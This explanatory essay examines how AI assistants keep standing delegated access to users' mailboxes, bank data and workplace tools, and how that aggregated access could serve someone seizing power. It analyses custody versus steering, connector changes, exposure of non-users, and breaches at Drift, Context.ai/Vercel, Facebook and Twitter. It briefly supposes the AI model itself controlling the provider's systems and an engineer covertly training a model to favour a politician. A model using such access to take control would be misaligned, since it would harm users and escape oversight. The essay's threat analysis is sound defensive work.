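# Mass access to user accounts through AI assistants: how it could serve a seizure of power or a misaligned model, and what could limit it

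## How AI assistants get and keep access to people's accounts

An AI assistant is a program, built around a large language model, that answers questions and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Much of what people want help with is in accounts that other companies host, such as mailboxes and bank accounts, so assistants now connect to those accounts. The user gives permission once, and the assistant's provider keeps a credential that lets its software use the account again later. Permission for software to read or act in a user's account on another service is called delegated access.

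Delegated access is convenient for one person and carries familiar risks, but it creates a different problem when one provider holds such permissions for a great many people. Whoever controls that provider's systems (its leaders, an employee, a government, conceivably the AI model itself) might then use all the accounts from one place in a bid for power. Few authors have written about exactly this danger, and much of the reasoning about it is inference from similar cases. The access is well documented, though, and the inference depends on its details, above all on who holds the credential and how long it keeps working.

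### One user and her mailbox

Ruth, an invented user, lives in the United States and runs a small business. She wants ChatGPT to find invoices in her Gmail, put the due dates in her Google Calendar, and check her bank account and tell her which clients have paid.

A user could give an AI assistant her Google password. Outside services once got access to accounts this way, and *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with it. The outside company had to store the password, typically in readable form. It got access to the whole account, with no time limit. A user who wanted to shut out one company had to change the password, which shut out all the others too. OAuth, the system this document standardises, gives the outside software its own credential, which the service can limit and cancel separately.

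When Ruth clicks "Connect", she signs in on a page that Google runs, so OpenAI never sees her password. Google then shows her a consent screen with the permissions that ChatGPT requests. A credential's scope is the list of things it permits, and it can be broad. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT connects two Google accounts, write access included* (2026), the scope ChatGPT requests for Gmail covers reading, composing and sending mail, and excludes only permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. The calendar scope covers both viewing and changing events. Ruth wanted help finding invoices, but by consenting she also permits OpenAI's software to send mail in her name.

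If she agrees, Google sends her browser back to OpenAI with an authorization code, which OpenAI's servers exchange for two tokens. A token is a string of characters that lets software use an account without the password. The access token gives the software access to the mailbox within the approved scope, but soon expires. The software then sends the refresh token, which can't open the mailbox itself, to Google's authorization server to get a new access token. Hardt's standard lets each service decide whether to issue refresh tokens. Google issues them to applications that need access for longer than one access token lasts, and tells developers to store them for future use.

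OpenAI therefore holds a refresh token for Ruth's mailbox. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), written for business customers, says that OpenAI encrypts this token and uses it to make a short-lived access token when a task needs one. OpenAI keeps the access token in memory during the request and then discards it. The language model never receives either token, because separate software attaches them to the model's requests. OpenAI's reason is that an attacker who plants instructions in text the model reads (a "prompt injection") then has little chance of getting the credentials out through the model. This is a sensible defence against theft, but it doesn't limit what the model can do in the account, since its requests still go through with the token attached.

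A token store is the system in which a provider keeps its users' tokens. It may belong to a different company from the one whose assistant the user thinks she is using. *Back to the Future*, a presentation by Luo, Wang and colleagues for the Black Hat security conference, describes "token managers" that AI platforms run for outside developers. Each entry links one tool, one agent and one user. In the increasingly popular design, the agent's developer keeps only a non-secret reference number, and the platform keeps the token. One platform's store can therefore hold the tokens of many different assistants' users, which makes work easier for small developers but also concentrates the credentials.

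Ruth does not have to be present for any of this. According to Google's *Using OAuth 2.0 for Web Server Applications*, a properly authorised web application can use an account while the user is interacting with the application or after the user has left. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, so Ruth can have each incoming email checked for an invoice while she sleeps. If an action needs her approval, the task pauses until she reviews it.

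Some business customers grant more extensive access through OpenAI's "sync apps", which copy content from a connected service into an index and update it every hour. In the version that administrators manage, a single administrator uses privileged credentials to authorise access to a whole organisation's documents, and individual employees do nothing. ChatGPT is then supposed to show each employee only what that employee is allowed to see, but the credentials give access to much more.

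Ruth can end the access from either side. She can disconnect Gmail in ChatGPT's settings, or open the list of linked apps in her Google account and select "Remove access". This is called revocation, which means cancelling a permission so that its tokens stop working. Once a Google refresh token is revoked, developers can only ask the user to go through the consent screen again, as the software company Nango explains in *Google OAuth invalid grant token has been expired or revoked*. Revocation does not delete data the software has already copied. Google warns users that they may have to ask the outside company to delete it, and OpenAI's *Google app for ChatGPT data controls FAQ* notes that disconnecting leaves existing conversations and saved memories in place.

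### Why permissions outlast their purpose

Standing access is delegated access that stays usable until someone revokes it, without new approval for each task. OAuth does not require standing access. A service can decline to issue refresh tokens, and Google sometimes lets users choose how long an outside app may have access. Usually, though, the permission does not end when the task does. If Ruth stops using ChatGPT for her invoices in April, neither Google nor OpenAI can tell that she has finished.

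Ruth's ordinary habits will not end the assistant's access either. *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019) explains that a refresh token and the browser session in which the user consented to it have separate lifetimes. Ruth can sign out of Google, and the token will keep working until an event such as revocation or six months without use. The six-month limit would end a permission that no software was still using. But Nango advises developers to use each token at least every few days so that it never reaches the limit, and an assistant that watches a mailbox for new messages presumably does so anyway. OpenAI typically deletes a token when the user's account is gone, someone has switched the app off, or the user has lost access to the underlying resource, but does not list the end of a task as a typical trigger.

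ChatGPT's own settings add a source of confusion. A user can choose how often it must stop for approval, from "Always ask", through options that let it read freely or take low-risk actions, to "Allow all actions", which OpenAI offers only for some individual apps and accounts and labels as carrying elevated risk. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* is explicit that changing this setting does not revoke any access already granted. (OpenAI's documents are not quite consistent about approvals. The whitepaper has a flat statement that ChatGPT requires confirmation before it writes to an outside service, whereas the help page describes eligible personal accounts for which supported actions run without further prompts.)

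Google enforces the scope of access, while OpenAI enforces the approval setting in its own software. If Ruth never granted access to her contacts, Google's servers will refuse a request for them, whoever at OpenAI sends it. If she switches the approval setting to "Always ask", however, the token OpenAI stores still permits everything it did before. The new setting protects her from an assistant's mistakes, but it protects her from someone who controls OpenAI's systems only if that person leaves the software unchanged.

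### The bank, and routes without a consent screen

Ruth's bank account connects to ChatGPT differently, through Plaid, an intermediary that is linked to more than 12,000 financial institutions and passes data from them to apps. According to OpenAI's *Finances in ChatGPT*, she opens the Finances page, selects "Connect with Plaid", signs in and chooses which institutions to link. After that the data syncs automatically. OpenAI's troubleshooting advice covers mistyped and changed usernames, which implies that customers of at least some banks enter their bank login in Plaid's own form.

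Ruth's bank records now pass through two companies, Plaid and OpenAI. If she disconnects the account in ChatGPT, OpenAI deletes the synced data and Plaid deletes the data tied to that connection, both within 30 days. Any other apps she has linked through Plaid keep their access. Plaid serves more than 9,000 apps and services, so it holds permissions from a great many people, most of whom probably think of it, if at all, as a screen they once clicked through.

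Other routes to an account have no consent screen and no scope. *Bring Your Own Agent* (The Hacker News, 2026), an article for corporate security staff, lists several. Its tone is promotional, but the list is useful.

- **A browser session.** The assistant operates a browser in which the user is already signed in. It can then do on that website more or less whatever the user can do, unless the site demands a further check.
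- **A stored password.** Many agents can sign in by themselves with passwords saved in their browser. To the website this looks like the user logging in, so no entry for the assistant appears in the user's list of linked apps. Changing the password is the sure way to shut the assistant out, which is the defect that OAuth's designers set out to remove.
- **A long-term key.** Some services let users create keys for programs, and an agent can use one of these where no official connection exists.
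- **The user's own computer.** A local agent such as OpenClaw, which is open-source, reaches whatever the machine can reach. Meta's assistant Muse has had a Mac app since September 2026. If the user agrees, the app can read her mail, calendar, notes and files, and she can also choose to open the whole disk to it.

OAuth gives users more control than a browser session or a stored password, because it limits what the software may do and leaves a record that the user can find and cancel. Some services object to the alternatives. Amazon, for example, blocks Muse because Muse does not identify itself as a bot while browsing. The methods also differ in where credentials are stored. OpenAI stores the OAuth tokens for ChatGPT, while a local agent may keep its credentials on the user's machine. To use those credentials, the agent's developer would have to work through the software on each machine,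 for instance by sending an update. Some designs keep tokens away from the assistant's provider altogether, but in most mainstream products of 2026 the provider holds them.

### What the assistants can read and what they can do

At the end of 2026 ChatGPT can read and send Gmail, change calendar events, and read but not change Google contacts. In Google Drive it can create, update, share, move and delete files, if the user or her organisation has allowed it. Since 28 August it has accepted several Google accounts at once, so it can use a personal and a work mailbox in the same conversation. It also connects to workplace systems such as Outlook, SharePoint, Slack and GitHub.

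So far, ChatGPT can read users' financial accounts but cannot move money, pay bills or trade. OpenAI launched the bank connection on 15 May 2026 for American subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan, with support for more than 12,000 institutions. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* reported that, at launch, ChatGPT could see balances, transactions, investments and debts but not full account numbers, and could not make changes. The search company Perplexity had added a Plaid connection the day before. OpenAI has since opened the feature to free users in the United States and added credit reports from the credit bureau Experian.

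Even read-only access can be very valuable to whoever holds it. In The Record's *Experts warn of privacy risks*, two experts discussed the risks to individual users. Diana Kelley of the security firm Noma Security called view-only access "meaningfully safer" than access that can move money, but said that anyone who takes over a ChatGPT account may get a consolidated picture of its owner's debts, spending and goals. Ridhi Shetty of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, added that such records reveal a person's habits, vulnerabilities and relationships.

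Google itself hosts Gmail, Calendar and Drive, so no outside company can refuse Gemini a token for them. Gemini reaches other services through "Connected Apps". Rijo (2026), in *Gemini gains 14 third-party apps including Experian and Adobe*, counts 27 outside partners that Google named in two announcements, on 12 August and 23 September. They range from project software such as Airtable and monday.com to Peloton and SeatGeek. The actions Gemini may take differ by app, and Google lists them in its settings. On the web and on iPhones, connected apps work only if the user leaves on a setting that retains her Gemini activity. Disconnecting an app removes nothing from that activity record, and deleting the record does not delete data a partner has already received.

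For Claude, the best overall figures come from PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of such connections. Its *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* is PromptArmor's study of both companies' directories in the early summer of 2026. A connector is the link between an assistant and one outside service, and each connector offers a number of tools, meaning single actions such as searching a mailbox or sending a message. These were the totals at the end of June:

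| | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Connectors in the directory | 535 | 1,933 |
| Tools they offer | 7,750 | 20,214 |
| Share of tools that can write | 27.3% | 31.5% |
| Share of connectors with at least one writing tool | 55% | 46% |

OpenAI flagged 2,415 of the ChatGPT tools as able to delete or overwrite something. These counts cover what is available and do not show how many people have connected anything. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes controls that let organisations using Claude restrict individual connectors and tools. Data can also travel further than the user expects. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of 487 Claude connectors appeared to call a second AI service to fulfil a request.

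### Connectors that change after approval

A headline on the Russian site SecurityLab overstates the PromptArmor study that its article draws on. The headline's claim, which circulated in July 2026, was that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks and nobody had warned the users. The article is Antipov (2026), *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту?* (roughly, "Think you know what rights you gave your AI agent?").

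From the middle of May to the end of June, PromptArmor tracked changes to 2,517 connectors that were already live. It found changes in 931 of them, or 37%. These included new tools, rewritten tool descriptions, different inputs and new network addresses, as well as changes to permissions themselves. The most common changes were added tools (1,686) and rewritten descriptions (1,127). Rewriting a description matters because the model relies on it to decide when to use a tool, but it does not widen the connector's permissions.

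The connectors added 86 new OAuth scopes. Even if each had come from a different connector, that would be 3.4% of the sample, and they were probably far more concentrated. Slack's connector went from 1 scope to 34, Brex added 16 and Dropbox went from none to 8, so these three may account for 57 of the 86. Another 21 connectors went from read-only to having tools that create, edit or delete. The 2,517 connectors described as "already live" must include many that arrived during the study, because PromptArmor's own directory counts add up to 1,442 in early May and 2,468 at the end of June. PromptArmor also has an obvious interest in the finding.

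I would not dismiss the study on those grounds, however, because the more important changes may be the ones that involve no new scope.

A token permits only what the user approved, so a connector that needs a wider scope has to send the user back to the consent screen. According to OpenAI's FAQ on Google apps, existing connections survive when new scopes appear, but users may have to reconnect before a new action works. A new tool that fits within an already approved scope doesn't require new consent. Ruth's Gmail permission already covers sending, so OpenAI could add any number of tools that send mail without Google asking her to approve them. OpenAI's whitepaper describes something similar for organisations. When an administrator allows both read and write actions for an app, ChatGPT by default also enables any actions the app gains later.

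### The missing count

OpenAI's whitepaper and help pages give no figure for how many accounts people have connected in this way, and neither The Next Web nor Rijo reports one for ChatGPT or Gemini. The 200 million figure in circulation is OpenAI's number for people who ask ChatGPT about money in a month, most of whom may never have linked a bank. The 12,000 institutions are the banks and brokers that Plaid can reach, whether or not any ChatGPT user has an account there. Total user numbers would be an even worse substitute, since a person can use an assistant daily and connect nothing, or connect three mailboxes and forget about them. The useful figure would be the number of working refresh tokens each provider stores, broken down by scope. The providers could count them, and the services that issued the tokens could do the same for their own users.

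## What changes when one party can reach very many accounts

Suppose that several hundred million other people have connected their mailboxes to ChatGPT, as Ruth did. Her own permission hasn't changed. Google's consent screen described it accurately, and she can still revoke it. But OpenAI's systems now have standing access to all of these people's mailboxes, and someone who controlled those systems could use all the mailboxes together.

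Aggregated access is standing access from one point of control to very many people's accounts. Its holder is the person, organisation or model that actually controls it, which may not be the company named on the consent screen.

### Five quantities

The extent of aggregated access depends on how many people it covers, how broad its scope is, how long it lasts, whether it allows acting as well as reading, and whether the holder can act in every account at once. Ruth's permission for Gmail already rates fairly high on scope, duration and action, since it covers reading and sending and lasts until she ends it. The other two factors, the number of people and the ability to act in all their accounts at once, come from OpenAI's position rather than hers.

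Acting everywhere at once is the least familiar of the five changes. A party with access to many accounts could act in all of them by giving one instruction to software. A secret service that had recruited ten thousand clerks could also reach a great many files, but it would have to instruct each clerk, and any of them might refuse or talk.

The access a holder needs depends on its purpose. Watching people requires sustained access but not permission to write. A single coordinated act might need only an hour of access. The number of people is also a crude measure, because access to the mailboxes of one parliament's staff could matter more than access to a million mailboxes chosen at random. No particular number makes access "aggregated", and an administrator who connects a firm of 400 people has the same kind of power on a small scale.

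### Neighbouring cases

A large data collection is a copy of what people wrote or did up to some date. Access to many accounts keeps supplying new material and may let the holder act through those accounts. The copy is worse in one respect, though, because users can't recall it the way they can revoke access.

High market share is different again, since many users of a product may have connected nothing to it.

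A botnet, a network of computers that a criminal has infected and commands from a distance, is closer, because one operator can direct all the machines. Botnets can also be large. *Quantifying Surveillance in the Networked Age* (Radaelli, Sapiezynski and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that the Judy malware infected 36 million Android devices. But a botnet's operator is an intruder whom device owners, security firms and the police all want to remove, whereas an assistant's provider has its users' permission and the services accept its tokens. Misuse would therefore arrive by the same route as ordinary requests and would probably be harder to notice.

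Through an assistant, OpenAI's access can extend across a user's Gmail, Outlook, Slack and bank accounts, which no single host could see together before. For someone who keeps everything in a Google account, an assistant adds little to what Google could already reach, because Google hosts every Gmail mailbox and needs no token to open one.

OpenAI's access is also weaker than Google's in one way, because it depends on the hosts. Google could stop accepting OpenAI's tokens at any time, while Gemini does not face that risk in Gmail. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of who should decide whether an agent may operate an account, describes the hosting platform as having a strong veto over automated use. The paper treats this veto as partly a drawback, since it discourages investment in agents, and proposes protecting certified agents from exclusion if they meet conditions such as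 being revocable and auditable.

### Custody and steering

Someone can control the accounts in two ways, and most of what follows depends on the distinction between them. Custody means holding the credentials or being able to make a system use them. Steering means being able to decide what an assistant does with its legitimate access, through its training, instructions or software.

A thief who copied OpenAI's token store and the keys needed to use it would have custody. He could send requests to Google from his own software, where ChatGPT's approval settings would not apply. An engineer who secretly trained ChatGPT to favour one politician would have steering, but no access to the tokens. She could affect Ruth's mailbox only while the assistant was working there, within the scope Ruth granted and subject to any approvals the software still enforced.

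*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to see how access and steering fit together. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and it separates the entity that sets goals from the system it uses to pursue them. That system senses, decides and intervenes in a loop. In Ruth's mailbox, the token makes it possible to sense (read her mail) and intervene (send mail), while the model decides, and steering influences those decisions.

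The loop also shows why custody alone used to be less useful. Chin and colleagues require that a system have enough capacity to handle the obstacles it meets, and a thief with a hundred million mailboxes could never have read them all. Today he could use his own language model to read them, and someone inside an AI company would already have one available.

Measures that protect custody, such as keeping tokens out of the model's reach, may do nothing about steering.

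### Where control over many accounts sits

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "singular governance" for an arrangement in which one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and controls the computers and software they run on. Its examples come from inside companies, such as agents that handle IT help-desk requests. A consumer assistant fits only partly. Ruth chooses the task and grants the permission, while the provider controls nearly everything underneath. Control over many users' accounts can come from five places there:

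- The token store gives custody directly, to anyone who can both read it and decrypt it.
- The serving software takes Ruth's request, calls the model, attaches the token and applies her approval setting. Someone who can change this code has custody and steering together, without copying a single credential. It is probably the most powerful of the five.
- The model weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how the model responds. Every conversation with that model uses the same weights, so a disposition trained into them is present in all the accounts from the day of release. Training is a slow and imprecise tool compared with editing code, but its results are much harder for a colleague to read.
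- Standing instructions are text that the provider puts in front of every conversation. An employee with the right access can change them in minutes. They are in plain language, so anyone who opens the file can see what they ask for.
- The update channel delivers new versions of an app to people's phones and computers. It matters most where credentials stay on the user's machine.

One company need not control all five. A developer might build an assistant on another company's model and leave the tokens with a platform's token manager, so that three companies are involved. This could be a safeguard if using an account required all three to cooperate. In practice, any one of them may be able to use an account without the others, so the arrangement can just as easily add places where something can go wrong.

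Many assistants can also act alike when nobody is directing them. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents built by different firms on similar models and data may converge on the same strategies without collaborating. This could do damage, but it gives nobody power over the accounts unless someone can choose what the agents converge on.

### People who never connected anything

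An assistant with access to Ruth's mailbox can read her clients' messages to her, even if those clients have refused to use any AI assistant. A party with access to many accounts can therefore also read messages from people who never agreed to give it access.

An AI assistant can reach an email conversation if at least one participant has connected a mailbox to the assistant. If a share p of people have done so, and the k people in a conversation did so independently of each other, the probability that none of them has connected a mailbox is (1−p)^k. The probability that at least one has is therefore 1−(1−p)^k. With p = 0.2, this rough estimate is 36% for two people and 67% for five.

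| Share connected | 2 people | 5 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% |

The 20% is an illustration, since no provider has published the real number. If all of ChatGPT's roughly 1.1 billion monthly users had connected a mailbox, the worldwide share would be about 13%. The share could be much higher in one country or profession.

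Radaelli and colleagues proved the two-person case for networks of any shape. If the exposed people are a random selection, the expected share of links that an observer can see depends only on how many people there are and how many of them are exposed. They also considered someone who is not exposed herself. On average, an observer sees about a share p of her links, or 20% in this example. But the observer is likely to see some of almost everyone's links. A person with 20 correspondents has a 99% chance (1−0.8^20) that at least one of them is exposed.

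The weak assumption is that people connect their accounts independently of each other. People take up new tools together with their colleagues and friends, so connected people probably write to each other more than chance would predict. The holder then sees many conversations from both ends and fewer conversations overall. For pairs, if r is the correlation between the two people's choices, the 36% becomes 36% − 16% × r, which is 28% at a correlation of 0.5. At a correlation of 1, connected people write only to each other, and the figure is 20% for groups of any size. Companies whose administrator connects everyone come close to this for their internal mail. The figure rises if connected people send more mail than others do, because they then take part in more conversations than their numbers suggest.

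A much higher figure from the same study does not apply here. Using four weeks of call and text records from 1.4 million phone customers, Radaelli and colleagues found that exposing 1% of people revealed 46% of all communications. That result is based on a rule once used in American phone surveillance, which let investigators also collect the records of everyone a target had contacted. Such a two-step search reveals more when some people are very well connected, and less when mutual friends form tight clusters. A token for Ruth's mailbox does not open her clients' mailboxes, so the relevant figure for 1% is the 2% in the table.

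Hill (2014) had run his own email server for almost 15 years to keep his personal mail out of big companies' hands. Gizmodo's *Google Has Most of Your Email, Even If You Don’t Use Gmail* reports that he found Google had delivered 57% of the messages he had replied to in the previous year. His correspondents were not a random sample, and he measured exposure to a mail company rather than an assistant, but an assistant with access to his correspondents' accounts could reach his messages in the same way.

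All of this concerns reading messages, but a holder can send them only from accounts that people have connected. If p is 20%, the holder can act through the accounts of only 20% of people, however many people's messages it can read.

### Three hard cases

Many password managers encrypt each user's vault on the user's own device, with a key that the company never receives. The company stores millions of people's passwords and cannot read them, so it has no aggregated access to their accounts. But the company also writes the app that unlocks the vault, and it could release an altered version that copies the passwords when users open their vaults. Having to release an update is still a real obstacle, because the update takes time to spread and leaves copies on users' machines that outsiders can examine.

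Plaid, the intermediary between Ruth's bank and ChatGPT, has aggregated access. A great many people have given it lasting permissions, which it can use from its own systems. These permissions are narrow in scope, and the connection that ChatGPT uses is read-only. Plaid's access doesn't depend on an assistant, so Plaid has custody but no assistant to steer. Aggregated access is older than AI assistants, which have mainly made it broader and added the ability to act.

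The need to distinguish custody from steering is clearest when an agent on the user's own computer calls a central company's model. If ten million people run such an agent, their credentials stay on ten million laptops, and a thief who broke into the model company would find no tokens. But the agent sends the model the text it needs to process, often including the user's mail, and carries out what the model proposes. Custody is therefore dispersed, while steering remains concentrated in the company's model. The Hacker News warns employers that a personal agent either runs on its vendor's computer or blends into the employee's, where an IT department will have trouble spotting it, but the agent's location matters much less for steering.

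When a model company reaches accounts through agents on users' own machines, its access is weaker and slower than a central token store would give it. The company can do nothing in an account until the agent next calls the model, so a laptop that is switched off is out of reach. The agent's software can refuse certain actions, and users may be able to switch to another company's model. The agent's developer may have more of this aggregated access than the model company does, because it can update the software.

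### How concentrated the providers are

The best public evidence on concentration measures use, which is a poor stand-in for connected accounts, and the measures disagree. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the analytics firm Apptopia, and Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reported Sensor Tower's. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026) summarised Similarweb's estimates of web visits, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covered Graphite's calculation from Similarweb data.

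| Measure | Date | Origin | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App market share | early 2026 | Apptopia | 45.3% | 25.2% |
| Monthly users | end of May 2026 | Sensor Tower | 46.4% | 27.7% |
| Web visits, seven chatbots | October 2026 | Similarweb | 56.6% | 24.7% |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots | September 2026 | Graphite | over 81% | under 10% |

The market for AI assistants is concentrated, even by the figures that show ChatGPT's share declining. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, Sensor Tower's own summary, reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time people spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of 2026. Huang also reports that ChatGPT's share of users fell below half in March 2026. By Apptopia's measure, its share was 69.1% in January 2025. ChatGPT still has a majority of web visits and far more sessions than any other assistant,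 presumably because its users open it much more often.

A falling share is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a holder's reach depends on the number of people, not on the share. Tech Newsday puts monthly users at 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Dividing each number by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion every time, so the percentages appear to come from adding up the services' user counts, which counts a person who uses two assistants twice. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's monthly app users grew by 62% in a year, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). If Ruth connects the same mailbox to Claude as well, OpenAI's share of connected mailboxes may fall, but OpenAI can still access hers, and now a second company can too.

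Angry users can leave quickly, but uninstalling an assistant's app does not revoke the permissions they gave it. TechSpot reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by around 295% in one day in February 2026, after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Uninstalling the app is not among OpenAI's typical reasons for deleting a token, so some of those who left in protest probably left working tokens behind.

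## Past cases in which one breach opened many accounts

In 2025 and 2026 intruders stole large numbers of stored tokens from two makers of AI products, both far smaller than OpenAI. Facebook lost control of users' accounts in 2018 because of faulty code, and Twitter did in 2020 after intruders deceived its staff. As far as anyone knows, none of these intruders was trying to seize power, but the cases are good evidence of how an outsider gains control of many accounts and how long that control lasts.

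### Tokens stolen from an AI chat product

Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is used by companies to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records, and Drift's systems stored the OAuth tokens for those connections. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* quotes Tyler McLellan, an analyst at Google, as saying that one token stolen from Salesloft gave the attackers access to the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

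The attackers had been inside Salesloft for months by then. The Hacker News (2025) reports that they used the company's account on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, from March to June 2025. They downloaded code, added a guest user and looked around the Salesloft and Drift systems. Later they entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop noted that when Salesloft disclosed this in September, it did not explain how the attackers got into the GitHub account.

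The attackers used the tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, an advisory from Google's security researchers (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A program automated the theft, so the attackers could take data from many organisations without breaking into each one separately. They exported large amounts of data and then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Google believed that finding these credentials was their main purpose. When McLellan spoke to CyberScoop in late August, Google's incident responders had not seen the attackers use any of the credentials in the ongoing investigations.

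The figure usually given for this case, 700 organisations, is Google's count of those "potentially impacted". The Hacker News reported in September that 22 companies had confirmed an impact, and Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers". These accounts could all be honest. Some companies may have found nothing in their logs, others may have kept quiet, and Salesforce had an obvious interest in a modest description. Google's figure is a fair estimate of how many organisations were within reach, but not of how many lost data. Both figures are counts of organisations, and one organisation's customer records can cover thousands of people, most of whom had probably never heard of Drift.

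Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of the Drift application's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August, and the attacks on Salesforce customers stopped.

Salesloft first said that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. But on 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts on Google Workspace, the version of Gmail and Drive that Google sells to organisations. Google then revoked those tokens too. So some stolen tokens seem to have stayed usable for about a week after the main revocation, because nobody yet knew they had been stolen.

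OAuth's built-in limits still meant that the attackers could read only the mailboxes that someone had connected to Drift, and could not reach other accounts in the same organisation. The attackers deleted the export jobs they had run, but the logs survived, so victims could still check them for signs of the attack.

### One employee's permission to an AI tool

The Drift attackers were looking for a way to move from one system into the next. In the spring of 2026, someone did this, starting from a small AI company called Context.ai.

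Context.ai launched an "AI Office Suite" for consumers in June 2025. Its agents built documents and spreadsheets and, with the user's permission, took actions in the user's other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts other companies' websites and software, signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. In its *Security Update* (2026), Context.ai says that Vercel's own Google settings appear to have let an employee grant such broad access.

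Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) reconstructs the events, and Vercel (2026) gives its own account of the later ones:

1. In about February, malware called Lumma Stealer infected the computer of a Context.ai employee, reportedly after the employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox. It copied the employee's logins.
2. In March the attacker used these to enter Context.ai's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens of some consumer users.
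3. One token let the attacker take over the Vercel employee's Google account, and from there the employee's Vercel account.
4. The attacker moved on into Vercel's internal systems and read customers' "environment variables". These are settings that software reads when it runs, and developers often keep passwords and keys for other services in them. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive so that nobody can read it back, and the attacker got the ones that customers had not marked.

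Vercel's customers had no dealings with Context.ai and no way of knowing that its security mattered to them. The attackers may also have tried keys stolen from Vercel on other services. One Vercel customer reported that on 10 April, nine days before Vercel disclosed the breach, OpenAI warned him about a leaked key that he said he had kept only in Vercel. Trend Micro rightly treats this as a single public report, but it is plausible that the attackers tried the keys, since stolen keys are of little use otherwise.

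Vercel has given only rough figures for the number of victims. It thinks the theft from Context.ai may have affected hundreds of users across many organisations. It first said the breach affected a "limited subset" of its own customers, and later added a small number of accounts. Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, said he strongly suspected that AI had sped up the attackers, because they moved so fast and knew Vercel's product so well. Both observations would also be consistent with a skilled group using good scripts.

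Context.ai noticed the break-in in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, informed one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the whole cloud environment. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably taken the tokens. Shutting down the environment had not revoked them. Neither company's statement gives the date the stolen tokens stopped working.

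Vercel had to give its customers similar advice about their own secrets. Deleting a project, or even the whole Vercel account, would not protect customers, because a stolen database password would still open the database. They had to replace each secret at the service that accepted it. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, six months after disclosing it.

### Facebook in 2018

The attackers at Facebook did not steal from a token store, because Facebook's own code made the tokens for them. (Hackers who later stole a Microsoft signing key could likewise produce valid tokens instead of having to find them.)

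The Irish Data Protection Commission (2024), which regulates Facebook's European business, describes a fault in Facebook that dated from July 2017. A feature called "View As" let a user see her page as another person would see it. If she opened the video uploader there, together with a tool for birthday greetings, Facebook generated a token with full permissions for that person's account. Whoever had the token could log in as that person and do the same to someone else.

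Rosen (2018) explained for Facebook, in *An Update on the Security Issue*, that attackers wrote scripts in September 2018 to exploit a flaw in the site. They began with accounts they already controlled and moved from friend to friend until they had reached about 400,000 people. They then used the friend lists of some of those people to take access tokens for about 30 million. They collected names and contact details from 15 million people. From another 14 million they also took details such as religion, home town, the last ten places where the person had checked in, and the 15 most recent searches. They took nothing from the remaining million, which is presumably why the Irish Data Protection Commission puts the total at about 29 million.

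The attackers could also have used the tokens to take over the accounts. Because people use Facebook to sign in to other companies' apps, the attackers might have got into those apps as well. Facebook searched its logs for such access and had found no evidence of it by early October, according to *Facebook Login update* (Rosen, 2018).

An unusual spike in activity, which the Commission identifies as video uploads, began on 14 September and led Facebook to investigate. On 25 September the company established that this was an attack, and within two more days it had fixed the vulnerability and reset the tokens. It reset them for 90 million accounts before learning exactly whose tokens had been stolen. The attackers had reached 30 million of those accounts, and the owners of the other 60 million only had to log in again.

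The Commission fined Facebook's parent company €251 million in December 2024, more than six years after the breach. Most of that, €240 million, was for failing to build data protection into the system's design and default settings. The other €11 million was for an incomplete notification and poor records of the breach.

### Twitter in 2020

On 15 July 2020, attackers phoned Twitter employees and tricked some of them into giving up their logins. Some of these employees could not manage users' accounts, but their logins opened internal systems. There the attackers learned how the company worked and which colleagues to deceive next. They eventually gained access to the tools that Twitter's support staff used to help customers.

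With those tools, the attackers could start a password reset for a user's account, log in and post without the user's own password or tokens. A help desk that can reset passwords therefore also has custody of users' accounts.

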